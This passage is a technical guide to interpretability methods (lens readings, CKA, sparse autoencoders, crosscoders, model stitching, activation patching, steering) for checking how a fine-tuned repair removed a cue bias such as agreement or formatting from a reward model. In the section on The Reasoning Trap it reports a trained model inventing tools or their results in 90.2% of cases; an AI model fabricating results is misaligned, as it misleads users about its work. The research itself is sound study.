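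A lens curve shows when information takes the form that the readout uses, which can be long after the network has determined the outcome. This matters in practice for Skywork, whose preference appears late. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), replacing activations in 41 judge models first changed the verdict at a median depth of 0.58, before the verdict became readable. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also warns that later layers may not use what the lens decodes.

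The lens may reveal little about earlier layers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, trained two versions of a model that labels accounts on a Chinese social platform as risky, benign or borderline. Both had the same fine-tuning, but one first received extra training on about 70 million tokens of text, mostly about the platform's rules. For the sample risky and borderline accounts, the correct label's probability passed 0.1 near layer 30 in both versions. The final probability was higher with the extra training, at 0.50 against 0.35 for the risky account and 0.66 against 0.40 for the borderline one. The extra training had updated all the weights, but the lens shows its effect only near the end. The example includes only one account per class, so it can't establish how often this happens.

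If the curves diverge early, something in the early layers must differ, but if they diverge late, the repair could have acted almost anywhere. A late divergence is more informative when the gap rises as before and then falls, because this shows that the original contributions survived. Even then, the signal that triggers the late penalty may come from a change in earlier layers.

### Translating between layers

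Some of the delay occurs because intermediate layers use different coordinates from the final one. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical structure of the residual stream drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. The raw lens is also biased towards some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia language models differed by only 0.0068 bits.

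Their *tuned lens* learns a translation into the final layer's coordinates. For each layer it trains a matrix A_ℓ and a vector c_ℓ so that

TunedLens(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + c_ℓ)

matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The pair A_ℓ and c_ℓ is the *translator* for that layer, and the model's own weights stay frozen. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

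Adapting this to a reward model takes some care. If the normalisation is ignored, the translated reading is

w·(A_ℓ x_ℓ + c_ℓ) + b = (A_ℓᵀw)·x_ℓ + constant

A translator trained only to match the reward is just a linear probe that predicts the final reward from an intermediate layer. Training it to reproduce the whole final representation instead fits a full matrix, and either reward head can then score the output. With 4,096 coordinates, that matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so fitting it requires a large set of responses.

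Training a separate translator for each model can hide where the repair happened. Suppose that layer 20 is identical in both models and carries quality q and a cue c that is 0 or 1. The original model's reward is q + 3c, but the repaired model's last layers cancel the cue, so its reward is q. The original's translator learns to give the cue a weight of 3, and the repaired model's translator learns to give it a weight of 0. At layer 20, the lens then shows a gap of 3 for the original and 0 for the repaired model, so the repair appears to happen before that layer even though it happens after it.

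Using the original's translators for both models avoids this error. The gap at layer 20 is then 3 in both models, and it falls in later layers only in the repaired model. Belrose and colleagues provide evidence that translators can transfer in this way. They applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Compared with translators trained on Vicuna, the transferred translators were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text and not significantly different on a set of assistant conversations. The evaluator should repeat this check on the two reward models, using quality pairs.

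A shared translator also makes an early fix easier to see, because it can detect a feature at the last token before later layers turn it into reward. It still can't detect information that hasn't moved from the phrase to the last token. The choice of lens can affect what the early layers appear to contain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens dominated the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens but were a minority under the raw lens. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, by contrast, switching to a tuned lens made little difference, though that check used only 100 prompts and a single training run.

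### Same answers, different paths

*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) applies these readings to 17 language models and compares fine-tuning methods that give equally good answers. The main test uses 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a word or phrase, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. At each layer, Deng computes the score difference between the two candidate answers in one context and subtracts the same difference in the other context. This is almost the same calculation as the layer-by-layer cue gap of a judge model.

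The models' answers were at least 97% accurate in the main comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, but the middle layers often favored the wrong answer before the late layers corrected it. Deng calls the largest such shift toward the wrong answer between 25% and 90% of the network's depth the *wrong-dip*. To check that the lens didn't produce the dip, Deng also measured a causal version of it by transplanting middle-layer activations into a neutral context and seeing how strongly they pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

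The two versions can give very different results. For Llama, the raw lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant only 0.023. A tuned lens trained on the same kind of material as the test shrank the dip, and one trained on general text restored it. Deng concludes that the first tuned lens had learned to correct the pattern it was supposed to reveal. Translators for a reward model should likewise be trained on ordinary responses, excluding the cue pairs.

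For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Deng compared ordinary fine-tuning on the answers with a version that also penalised middle layers for leaning the wrong way:

| Training | Held-out accuracy | Dip under the raw lens | Causal dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 0.487 | 0.129 |
| Answers only | 100% | 0.652 | 0.360 |
| Answers and middle-layer penalty | 100% | 0.143 | 0.043 |

Both methods reached perfect accuracy, but training on the answers alone nearly tripled the causal dip, leaving more for the late layers to correct. The causal measure is needed here because the penalty acted directly on the lens readings. The pattern held for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but not for Llama-3-8B, whose causal dip started small and fell slightly with ordinary fine-tuning.

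Another experiment more closely resembles repairing a reward model. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B until each had completely reversed a preference. In Qwen, the last point at which the internal preference disagreed with the output moved later, from 0.52 to 0.64 of the network's depth. In Llama, it moved slightly earlier, from 0.44 to 0.41. Deng describes the Qwen change as a late patch over an intact old preference and the Llama change as a rewrite in the middle layers. In both models, about half of the total weight change was in the later half of the network, so the size of the updates did not distinguish the two cases. The Llama shift is small, and most of Deng's results outside the main 7-billion-parameter experiment come from single training runs.

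Deng also tested the late correction by scaling down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Removing that contribution entirely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 98% to 95%, but it changed the answer on 11% of the items with the largest dips and on none of those with the smallest. An evaluator could scale down the same layers in a repaired reward model and see whether the cue gap returns. In a model like Skywork, the last layers also supply most of the visible preference, so the test is informative only if the quality gap remains after the scaling.

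## Comparing whole representations and individual features

The reward lens shows only what lies along the reward head, and a probe detects only the cue it learned from its labels. A repair could have changed something that neither measures. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) scores how similar two models' activations are as a whole. *Sparse autoencoders* and *crosscoders* break the activations into thousands of features, which the evaluator can compare one by one.

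### How CKA works

The evaluator runs the same n responses through both models and saves one vector per response, from the same layer and position. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X for the original model and Y for the repaired one. After subtracting each column's mean, the evaluator computes linear CKA, which *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) writes as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

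where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. There is a second way to get the same number. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every two responses, then take the cosine between the two tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which popularised CKA for neural networks, explains it this way: first measure how similar the examples are to one another within each model, then compare the two patterns.

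CKA depends only on the dot products between inputs' representations, so it ignores any rotation of the whole space and any uniform scaling. This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates don't correspond, but it can hide the repair in a repaired model. Suppose fine-tuning moves the cue's trace from a coordinate that the head uses to one that was empty. The dot products stay the same, so CKA is exactly 1 even though the cue gap has closed. Changing only the head also leaves CKA at 1, because the formula doesn't include the head's weights. Since the repaired model inherits the original's coordinates, the evaluator can also report the relative difference between their representations, ‖X − Y‖ / ‖X‖, which detects a rotation.

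The evaluator computes CKA at every layer, once at the last token of the cue phrase and once at the last token of the response. Most of the variation among the raw activations comes from the prompts, so CKA on raw activations mainly measures how similarly the two models represent the prompts. Subtracting the uncued activation from the cued one in each pair removes much of that variation.

CKA can miss a change in the average difference because it subtracts column means. If the cue shifts every response by the same vector, centring removes that vector, so the repaired model could lose the entire average shift and still score 1 on what remains. The evaluator should therefore report the length of the average difference in each model and the cosine between the two averages, and use CKA only to compare how individual pairs depart from the average.

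Each score also needs a comparison with the corresponding score for the model fine-tuned on unrelated data. A CKA of 0.97 between the original and repaired models means little if the model fine-tuned on unrelated data also scores 0.97 against the original.

### Why neither a high nor a low score settles the question

Suppose a layer's activations vary along 100 independent directions with equal variance, and the repair deletes the one that carries the cue. The two models share 99 directions, so

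CKA = 99 / (√100 · √99) = √0.99 ≈ 0.995

The cue is gone, and the score has barely moved. If the direction's variance is λₖ and the variances of all the directions are λᵢ, deleting it gives

CKA = √(1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²)

CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so low-variance directions have little effect on it. If the cue's direction had a tenth of the variance of each of the others, deleting it would give a CKA of about 0.99995.

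Removing a dominant direction can lower CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested artificial representations in which the sizes of the directions fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing only the largest direction lowered CKA to 0.273. But a cue like agreement is unlikely to be the largest source of variation in a layer that also represents topic and language.

If the repair instead keeps the cue's direction and replaces 20 of the other 99 with new, unrelated ones, CKA falls to 80/100 = 0.80. The model that still represents the cue therefore looks much more changed than the model that lost it. Fine-tuning on any data can cause some drift of this kind. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that computing exactly the same function at a given step does not guarantee that two networks have a high linear CKA, because duplicated or rescaled features change the score.

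In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance. They counted the change as detectable once CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random starts. They had to delete 97% of the directions to reach that threshold, and by then a sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

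Ding and colleagues found that the *orthogonal Procrustes distance* was more sensitive than CKA. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the change after about 85% of the directions were removed, when the probe was at 70%. It is more sensitive to weak directions because it depends on variances, while CKA depends on squared variances. In the example with 100 directions, cutting the cue's variance to a tenth makes the effect of deleting the cue 100 times smaller under CKA but only 10 times smaller under the squared Procrustes distance.

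One of Ding and colleagues' tests involved shortcuts. They took 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a test where shared words wrongly suggest that the second sentence follows. They compared each copy's activations on ordinary sentences with those of the copy that did best on this test. The rank correlation between the difference in activations and the gap in accuracy on the test was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. A whole-representation score can therefore reflect reliance on a shortcut to some extent. When the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, the two measures' correlations on two other tests were lower, between 0.07 and 0.24.

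In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) worked out how far CKA can fall without any loss of information. They moved a subset of the responses far in one direction and left the rest alone. The score approached a limit that is often close to zero, even when the same linear classifier still separated the two groups with the same margins. If the next layer's weights are zero along that direction, the network's output doesn't change.

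In their formula, moving one response far enough lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.005, given 1,000 responses of typical length and an effective dimension of 25. An evaluator should therefore recompute the score without the few responses that have the largest activations. A cue also moves a subset of the responses, so a repaired model that shifts cued responses further than before, but at right angles to the head, gets a lower CKA with no change in reward.

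### Correcting for too few responses

CKA is biased upward when there are few responses and many coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices. When both have P columns and N rows, it reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Two sets of pure noise would score about 0.89 with 4,096 coordinates and 500 responses, and 0.08 with 50,000 responses. Real activations vary along fewer directions than they have coordinates, which should make the bias smaller, but a few hundred cue pairs are still too few for the standard formula.

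The bias comes from the diagonal of each table of dot products. Those entries are squared lengths, positive in every model, so they make any two tables look alike. The unbiased estimator sets them to zero, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) does in a version that works on small batches. If K and L are the two tables after that step, kᵢ and lᵢ are their row sums, and k and l are their totals, then

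H(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + k·l / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n−2) ] / (n(n−3))

corrected CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) · H(L, L) )

The corrected score ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means no more agreement than chance (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices of growing width, the standard score rose with the number of columns, while the corrected score stayed near zero. They also recommend an easy control, which is to shuffle the rows of one matrix so that the responses no longer match. The corrected score should then be about zero.

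Correction removes the bias in CKA scores, but the scores are still noisy. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of vision models, most forms of CKA stabilized only at about 10,000 images. The evaluator can usually collect that many ordinary responses but not that many clean cue pairs, so scores on cue pairs need confidence intervals.

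### CKA before and after training in *The Reasoning Trap*

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used CKA to compare the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The training data involved no tools, such as calculators or search functions, yet the trained model more often invented tools or used irrelevant ones. CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests that called for a tool.

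The network would have looked nearly unchanged on inputs from the training data, although it had changed a good deal on other inputs. A reward model could likewise change mainly on cue pairs or mainly on ordinary preference pairs, so an evaluator should compute CKA on both.

A second experiment gave a different pattern. After training on synthetic tool-use tasks, CKA in the first few layers fell to between 0.86 and 0.88, about as far on mathematics problems as on the tool-use tasks. When no tool was available, the model made up tools or results in 90.2% of cases, up from 34.8%. Yin and colleagues describe its CKA curve inconsistently, once as declining smoothly with depth and once as dropping sharply at the start, so it is hard to say at which layers the change occurred.

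The paper interprets the drop in CKA in the first experiment as a collapse of the model's tool representations. CKA alone can't support that interpretation, because the score would also fall if the representations had changed without losing any information about tools.

### Splitting activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation:

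x = c + Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ + e

where vⱼ is the direction of feature j, c is a constant and e is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training minimises ‖e‖² + λ Σⱼ|fⱼ|, so the second term keeps the number of active features small. The SAEs that Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, applied to reward models have 131,072 features for activations with 4,096 coordinates. People can often describe what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

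To find the features linked to a cue, the evaluator runs the cue pairs through the original model and ranks features by how much more strongly they respond when the cue is present. Sun and colleagues divide each feature's average increase by its variance across pairs, after putting both on a common scale, which favours features that respond consistently. They found that 50 pairs were too few, since only 3 of the top 10 features matched those chosen with 500 pairs, compared with 9 of the top 10 when they used 1,000 pairs.

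The next step is to apply the same SAE to both models. If it works on the final representation, the cue gap splits exactly into

w·Δh = Σⱼ Δfⱼ(w·vⱼ) + w·Δe

where Δfⱼ is the change in feature j when the cue is added. Suppose that a single agreement feature accounts for most of a 3-point gap:

| Model | Change in the feature | Weight in the head | Feature's contribution | Everything else | Cue gap |
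|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Encoding or routing change | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late cancellation by an opposing vector | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Head change | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the last layers instead rotate the cue away from w, the old feature will weaken and another will strengthen. Applying an SAE to an earlier layer's activations at the phrase helps distinguish an encoding change from a routing change.

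An SAE trained on the original model has no features for directions that are new in the repaired model. Those directions end up in the reconstruction error e, so the evaluator should compare the size of e in the two models and use the model fine-tuned on unrelated data to estimate how much of any increase is ordinary drift.

### Crosscoders and features that only seem to disappear

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary from both models at once. For each token it computes a single list of feature strengths, but each feature has two directions, vⱼ for the original model and v′ⱼ for the repaired one. Its training loss is

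‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ( ‖vⱼ‖ + ‖v′ⱼ‖ )

where e and e′ are the two reconstruction errors. If vⱼ and v′ⱼ are about equally long, the models share the feature. If v′ⱼ has length zero, the crosscoder reports that only the original has it. For a repair this looks like the ideal result, a list of the features that fine-tuning removed.

The list can be wrong, as Minder and colleagues have pointed out, because the penalty shortens every direction. Take a feature that is either off or active at strength 1, and suppose its true length in one model is b. Keeping a direction of length t costs (b − t)² + λt whenever the feature is active, and the lowest cost is at

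t = b − λ/2, or zero if b is less than λ/2

With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder assigns a length of 0.8 to a feature whose true length in the original model is 1. If the repair weakened that feature to a true length of 0.15, the crosscoder assigns it a length of exactly zero in the repaired model. The feature then appears to have vanished, although 15% of it remains and a later layer could still amplify it.

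A crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two, one for each model. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because two separate directions add as much to it as one pair when both are active. The result looks as if fine-tuning had removed one feature and added another.

Both errors are easy to check for. The evaluator takes the direction that supposedly exists only in the original model and measures the cue's shift along it in the repaired model's activations. A shift well above zero means the repaired model still has the feature. Training a second crosscoder on the original and the unrelated-data model also helps, because any features it reports as lost are unrelated to the cue.

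### What SteerRM found in six reward models

Sun and colleagues used SAEs to reduce a reward model's bias toward Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text) without changing the model's weights. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and remove the symbols to get plain versions. They then picked the 10 features that responded most consistently to the symbols, set them to zero while the reward model ran, and passed the rebuilt activations on to the next layers.

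Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse response. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy split and 1.0 point on the normal split. One would expect this pattern if the edit mostly removed the effect of formatting.

Sun and colleagues found that most of the 100 features most closely linked to formatting were in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32. Their SAEs came from the base language model and rebuilt the reward models' activations poorly above layer 9, so the result doesn't cover formatting features in the upper two thirds of the network. Even in the layers they used, rebuilding the activations without removing any feature changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, enough to obscure a small cue gap. To examine later layers, an evaluator would probably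 have to train an SAE on the reward model itself.

The early location also makes sense for one of the features, which responds to the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text. Detecting a symbol in the input takes almost no computation, so one would expect to find this feature in an early layer. Agreement with the user may well appear later, because detecting it requires comparing two parts of the text. Sun and colleagues tested politeness, but only for the effect of the edit. Adding polite phrases to the worse response lowered one model's accuracy on 200 questions from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the edit raised it to 66.0%.

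They also argue that SAEs are necessary, because a simpler edit failed. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at every layer reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But this edit is a poor test of removing a single direction, because it subtracts the same vector from every response, plain or formatted. That pushes plain responses away from normal activations without directly removing the difference between the two kinds.

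In the most relevant result for repairs, removing formatting features found in Skywork from the Tulu reward model raised Tulu's accuracy on the hard split from 33.9% to 62.3%. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy split and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal one. Removing Tulu's own features raised accuracy on the hard split less, to 44.2%, and left it almost unchanged on the normal split. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models share the features but use them differently. Similarly, the same features could be active in an original and a repaired model but affect the reward differently.

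### Neurons that track a bias

Individual neurons take less work to examine because they require no dictionary. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) recorded every neuron's activation at the last token and correlated it with five properties of the response: length, number of paragraphs, number of exclamation marks, number of bold markers, and word overlap with the prompt. They then set the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median activations so that these neurons no longer varied between responses.

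In both reward models that Shinoda and colleagues tested, these neurons were mostly in the early layers, except for the overlap neurons of one model, FsfairX. The neurons for length were mainly in the query projections. The other properties often increase with length, and the researchers correlated each one separately, so some "bold text" neurons may really track length.

Replacing the neurons had modest effects. On the hard split of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. GRM preferred the longer response in 51.7% of cases, down from 54.9%, while FsfairX's rate stayed at about 63%. Shinoda and colleagues point out that their tuning procedure selected only 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with 21,500 in GRM. It is also possible that FsfairX's most correlated neurons don't drive its bias.

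### From the location of a cue to the location of a repair

Even if the cue's features are in the early layers, a repair doesn't necessarily have to act there. The SteerRM result shows that the original models' bias depends partly on early features, so an encoding change there could close some of the gap, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would make that change. Liu and colleagues improved reward models on a different set of flaws by editing only the head, at the other end of the network.

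There is reason to expect the early features to survive, because a network must still recognise formatting symbols to judge code and tables or to penalise formatting. The sharp losses in Tulu suggest that removing such features can harm performance, which would push training toward changes later in the network.

The location of a cue is most useful for deciding where to measure. If the early features respond to the cue as strongly in the repaired model as in the original, the repair didn't remove them and must have acted on other features or later in the network. If they respond more weakly, and the unrelated-data model shows no such drop, that is evidence that the encoding changed. Testing whether the weaker response caused the gap to close requires putting the original activations back.

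## Swapping parts between the two models and steering along the cue

Measurements of activations can show that the repaired model differs from the original at some layer, but not that this difference closed the cue gap, even when repeated measurements agree. In a worked example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA showed the largest difference between a model and its fine-tuned version at the third-to-last layer. The pattern stayed almost the same with paraphrased prompts and new training seeds (correlations of 0.99), but the paper still calls that layer only a candidate because CKA is a correlational measure.

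To test a candidate, the evaluator has to change the computation and measure the reward. The evaluator can replace part of one model with the matching part of the other, or use *steering*, adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. If the cue gap changes, the altered part can affect it, which no probe score can establish.

### Joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other

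Stitching separately trained networks together requires a trained layer at the join, since their coordinates don't match. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares several designs for this layer and gets different results from each. An original and a repaired reward model can be stitched without this layer because they share an architecture and started from the same weights. Omitting it also makes the result easier to interpret, since a trained layer could learn to remove the cue by itself.

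*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech language models, builds two hybrids at every layer boundary. With O for the original model, R for the repaired one and L for the number of layers, they are

RO = [R layers 1 to n; O layers n + 1 to L]

OR = [O layers 1 to n; R layers n + 1 to L]

For a reward model, the procedure is:

1. Assign every parameter to one side of the join. Token embeddings go with the lower layers, and the final normalisation and the reward head go with the upper layers.
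2. Build both hybrids for each n, then run the cue pairs and the quality pairs through them.
3. Check the end point. At n = L, RO is the whole repaired network under the original final normalisation and head, so it must give the same gap as exchanging those parts alone.
4. Plot the cue gap and the quality gap against n.

If the repair used LoRA and the adapters are still separate from the base weights, the evaluator can build the hybrids by turning off the adapters above or below layer n, as long as the head and any other retrained weights are switched too.

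In an idealised 32-layer model, the share of the fix that RO reproduces would grow with n like this:

| Repair | n = 8 | n = 20 | n = 29 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routing change in the middle layers | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Late cancellation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Head change | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the cue is converted to reward only in the last few layers, the reward lens can't distinguish a change in encoding from a change in those layers. Stitching can, because the original model's upper layers still compute reward as before from whatever input they receive. If the repaired lower layers no longer supply the agreement feature, the gap closes, even when the conversion to reward would have happened only in the last layers.

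The curve, though, locates the weights that changed. Suppose the repaired early layers still encode agreement at the phrase but alter the last token's vector, so that attention heads in the middle layers no longer attend to the phrase. Stitching then places the fix in the early layers, even though its effect is on routing in the middle layers.

The evaluator can also swap a block from the middle of the network. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) did this with two versions of a 64-layer code model that differed in how often their programs ran out of time. Swapping the first and last 16 layers made almost no difference. Swapping eight middle layers reproduced roughly half of the shift in timeouts, and swapping the middle 32 reproduced all of it or slightly more.

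### Calculating the shares

Take a repair that lowers the cue gap from 1.7 to 0.3, and suppose that stitching after layer 16 gives these gaps:

| | Original upper layers | Repaired upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original lower layers | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Repaired lower layers | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The full fix is worth 1.4 points. The repaired lower layers on their own take the gap from 1.7 to 0.5, and the repaired upper layers on their own take it from 1.7 to 1.4:

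share of the lower layers = (1.7 − 0.5) / 1.4 = 86%

share of the upper layers = (1.7 − 1.4) / 1.4 = 21%

These shares measure *sufficiency*, meaning how much of the fix each half produces without the other. *Necessity* is how much of the fix disappears when one half of the repaired model reverts to the original. Putting the original lower layers back raises the gap from 0.3 to 1.4, which undoes 1.1 / 1.4 = 79% of the fix. Putting the original upper layers back raises it only to 0.5, which undoes 14%. Each hybrid therefore measures the sufficiency of the repaired half it keeps and the necessity of the repaired half it replaces.

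The two sufficiency shares add up to 107% because the halves overlap slightly, as the network and the head did when the evaluator split the gap between them. In other repairs the sum can be far from 100%:

| Repair | RO gap | OR gap | Lower share | Upper share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves that do the same job | 0.4 | 0.4 | 93% | 93% |
| Halves that need each other | 1.6 | 1.5 | 7% | 14% |

The two repaired halves could depend on each other if the lower layers write a new signal that only the repaired upper layers turn into a penalty. Removing either half would then bring back most of the gap, but someone who built only one of the two hybrids would conclude that the half they tested hardly mattered.

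*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) found such dependence in language models. It swapped the late layers of base and fine-tuned models while feeding them earlier-layer activations from either version. In all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers had more effect on top of tuned earlier layers than on top of base ones. But in OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers raised the score of the fine-tuned model's answer by more than three logits even on top of the base model's earlier layers. The paper recommends reporting the effect with both base and tuned earlier layers, since a change that shows up in the late layers may or may not depend on tuned earlier layers.

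Shares are best computed from the mean gaps, with a confidence interval from resampled prompts. Averaging the shares of individual pairs is unreliable because the denominator is near zero for any pair whose gap barely changed.

### Patching activations at chosen positions

*Cross-model activation patching* can be limited to a few tokens or components, whereas a stitched model switches from one network to the other at every token. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to find out why fine-tuning on arithmetic had made the language model LLaMA-7B better at a different task. The model had to read sentences about seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and name the contents of one box. LLaMA-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, were right 82% of the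 time.

Prakash and colleagues gave two models the same input and copied the outputs of attention heads in one model into the same heads in the other. Ordinary patching instead copies activations between runs of one model on different inputs. The team had already identified 72 heads in LLaMA-7B that performed the task and sorted them into four groups by role. When they copied in the fine-tuned outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying in the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also greatly improved accuracy.

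The result shows that activations from a fine-tuned model can work inside the original, which wasn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that training changed the name-fetching heads themselves, because their outputs also depend on everything the fine-tuned model computed before them. Prakash and colleagues patched only from the fine-tuned model into the original, so they tested whether the patched activations were sufficient but not whether they were necessary.

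To apply the method to a repaired reward model, the evaluator runs a response through the repaired model and saves the residual-stream vectors at one layer. They then run the same response through the original model, replace the vectors at the chosen positions with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers compute the reward. Doing this for both versions of each cue pair gives a patched cue gap. Replacing the vectors at every position gives the same reward as the hybrid made by stitching at that layer, so patching only some positions shows how much of the stitching result comes from them.

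Suppose the original model builds the agreement feature at the phrase by layer 12, moves it to the last token by layer 24, and turns it into reward after that. Patching the repaired activations into the original would give these gaps:

| Repair | Phrase, layer 12 | Last token, layer 24 | Last token, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding change | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Routing change | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
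| Late cancellation | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Head change | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The evaluator then puts the original model's activations into the repaired model. Wherever the first patch lowered the gap to 0.3, this reverse patch should raise it back to 1.7, unless the repair acts in several places.

In a real model, some information about the cue may already have moved out of the phrase by layer 12, and it may pass through other tokens, such as the full stop after the phrase, before reaching the last one. If patching the phrase and the last token explains little of the fix, the evaluator should also patch the tokens between them and try other layers.

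Cross-model patching runs both models on the same text, which avoids the mismatched words that probably disturbed the patches in the *reward-lens* study, where activations were copied between different responses. The study also found that a block's contribution agreed poorly with its patching effect, which is another reason to run patches instead of inferring their results from contributions.

When an evaluator patches one component at a time, the direction of the patch can determine which components look important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that needs information from both "Nobel" and "Peace". If the evaluator corrupts one part of a working run, damage to either word or to the neuron breaks the output. If the evaluator instead repairs one part of a corrupted run, only restoring the neuron helps, because the neuron needs both words.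 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch doesn't show that only the patched part could have had the effect. The effects of separate patches also may not be additive, because each effect includes interactions with the state of the model's other components, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026).

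### Swapping only attention or only feed-forward weights

Because only attention moves information between tokens, it can be informative to swap the repaired attention weights and the repaired feed-forward (MLP) weights into the original model separately and compute a share for each. Swapping the original weights into the repaired model measures necessity, as it does with layers.

Swapping weights can show whether training changed a component itself or only its inputs, which Prakash and colleagues' patches left open, because a component with repaired weights in an otherwise original model still receives original inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) swaps weights to compare a base language model with a specialised version, down to individual attention heads and MLP neurons. If patching a head's output closes the cue gap but swapping its weights doesn't, the head is probably passing on a change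 that training made earlier in the network.

Swapping a part between the models has no effect if the repair training left that part unchanged. He and colleagues attached adapters only to the query and value projections, so swapping the feed-forward weights of their model would do nothing. Swapping the query and value weights separately would be more useful, because it can distinguish a change in where the attention heads attend from a change in what they copy.

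If attention accounts for a large share of the effect, that doesn't prove that routing changed, because attention in the early layers also helps build the agreement feature. The evaluator should repeat the swap separately for layers before and after the point where a probe first detects the cue at the phrase.

### Steering along the cue direction

Both "less cue" and "less sensitivity to the cue" can close the gap, and steering helps tell them apart inside the network. Let p be the cue direction at one layer and position, scaled to length 1. The evaluator adds αp to the activation there, lets the remaining layers run, and records the reward r(α). The slope

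s = [r(α) − r(−α)] / 2α

is the change in reward per unit of movement along p. If δ is the cue's natural shift along p, the cue's effect through this direction should be about δ·s, provided the reward responds roughly linearly.

| Model | Shift δ | Slope s | δ·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Repair that leaves less cue | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Repair that lowers sensitivity | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

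This resembles the split at the reward head, except that the rest of the network takes the place of the head. It shares the weakness that rescaling a coordinate can change the shift and the slope without changing the reward. The evaluator should use the original model's direction in both models and check whether the cue has moved away from that direction in the repaired model.

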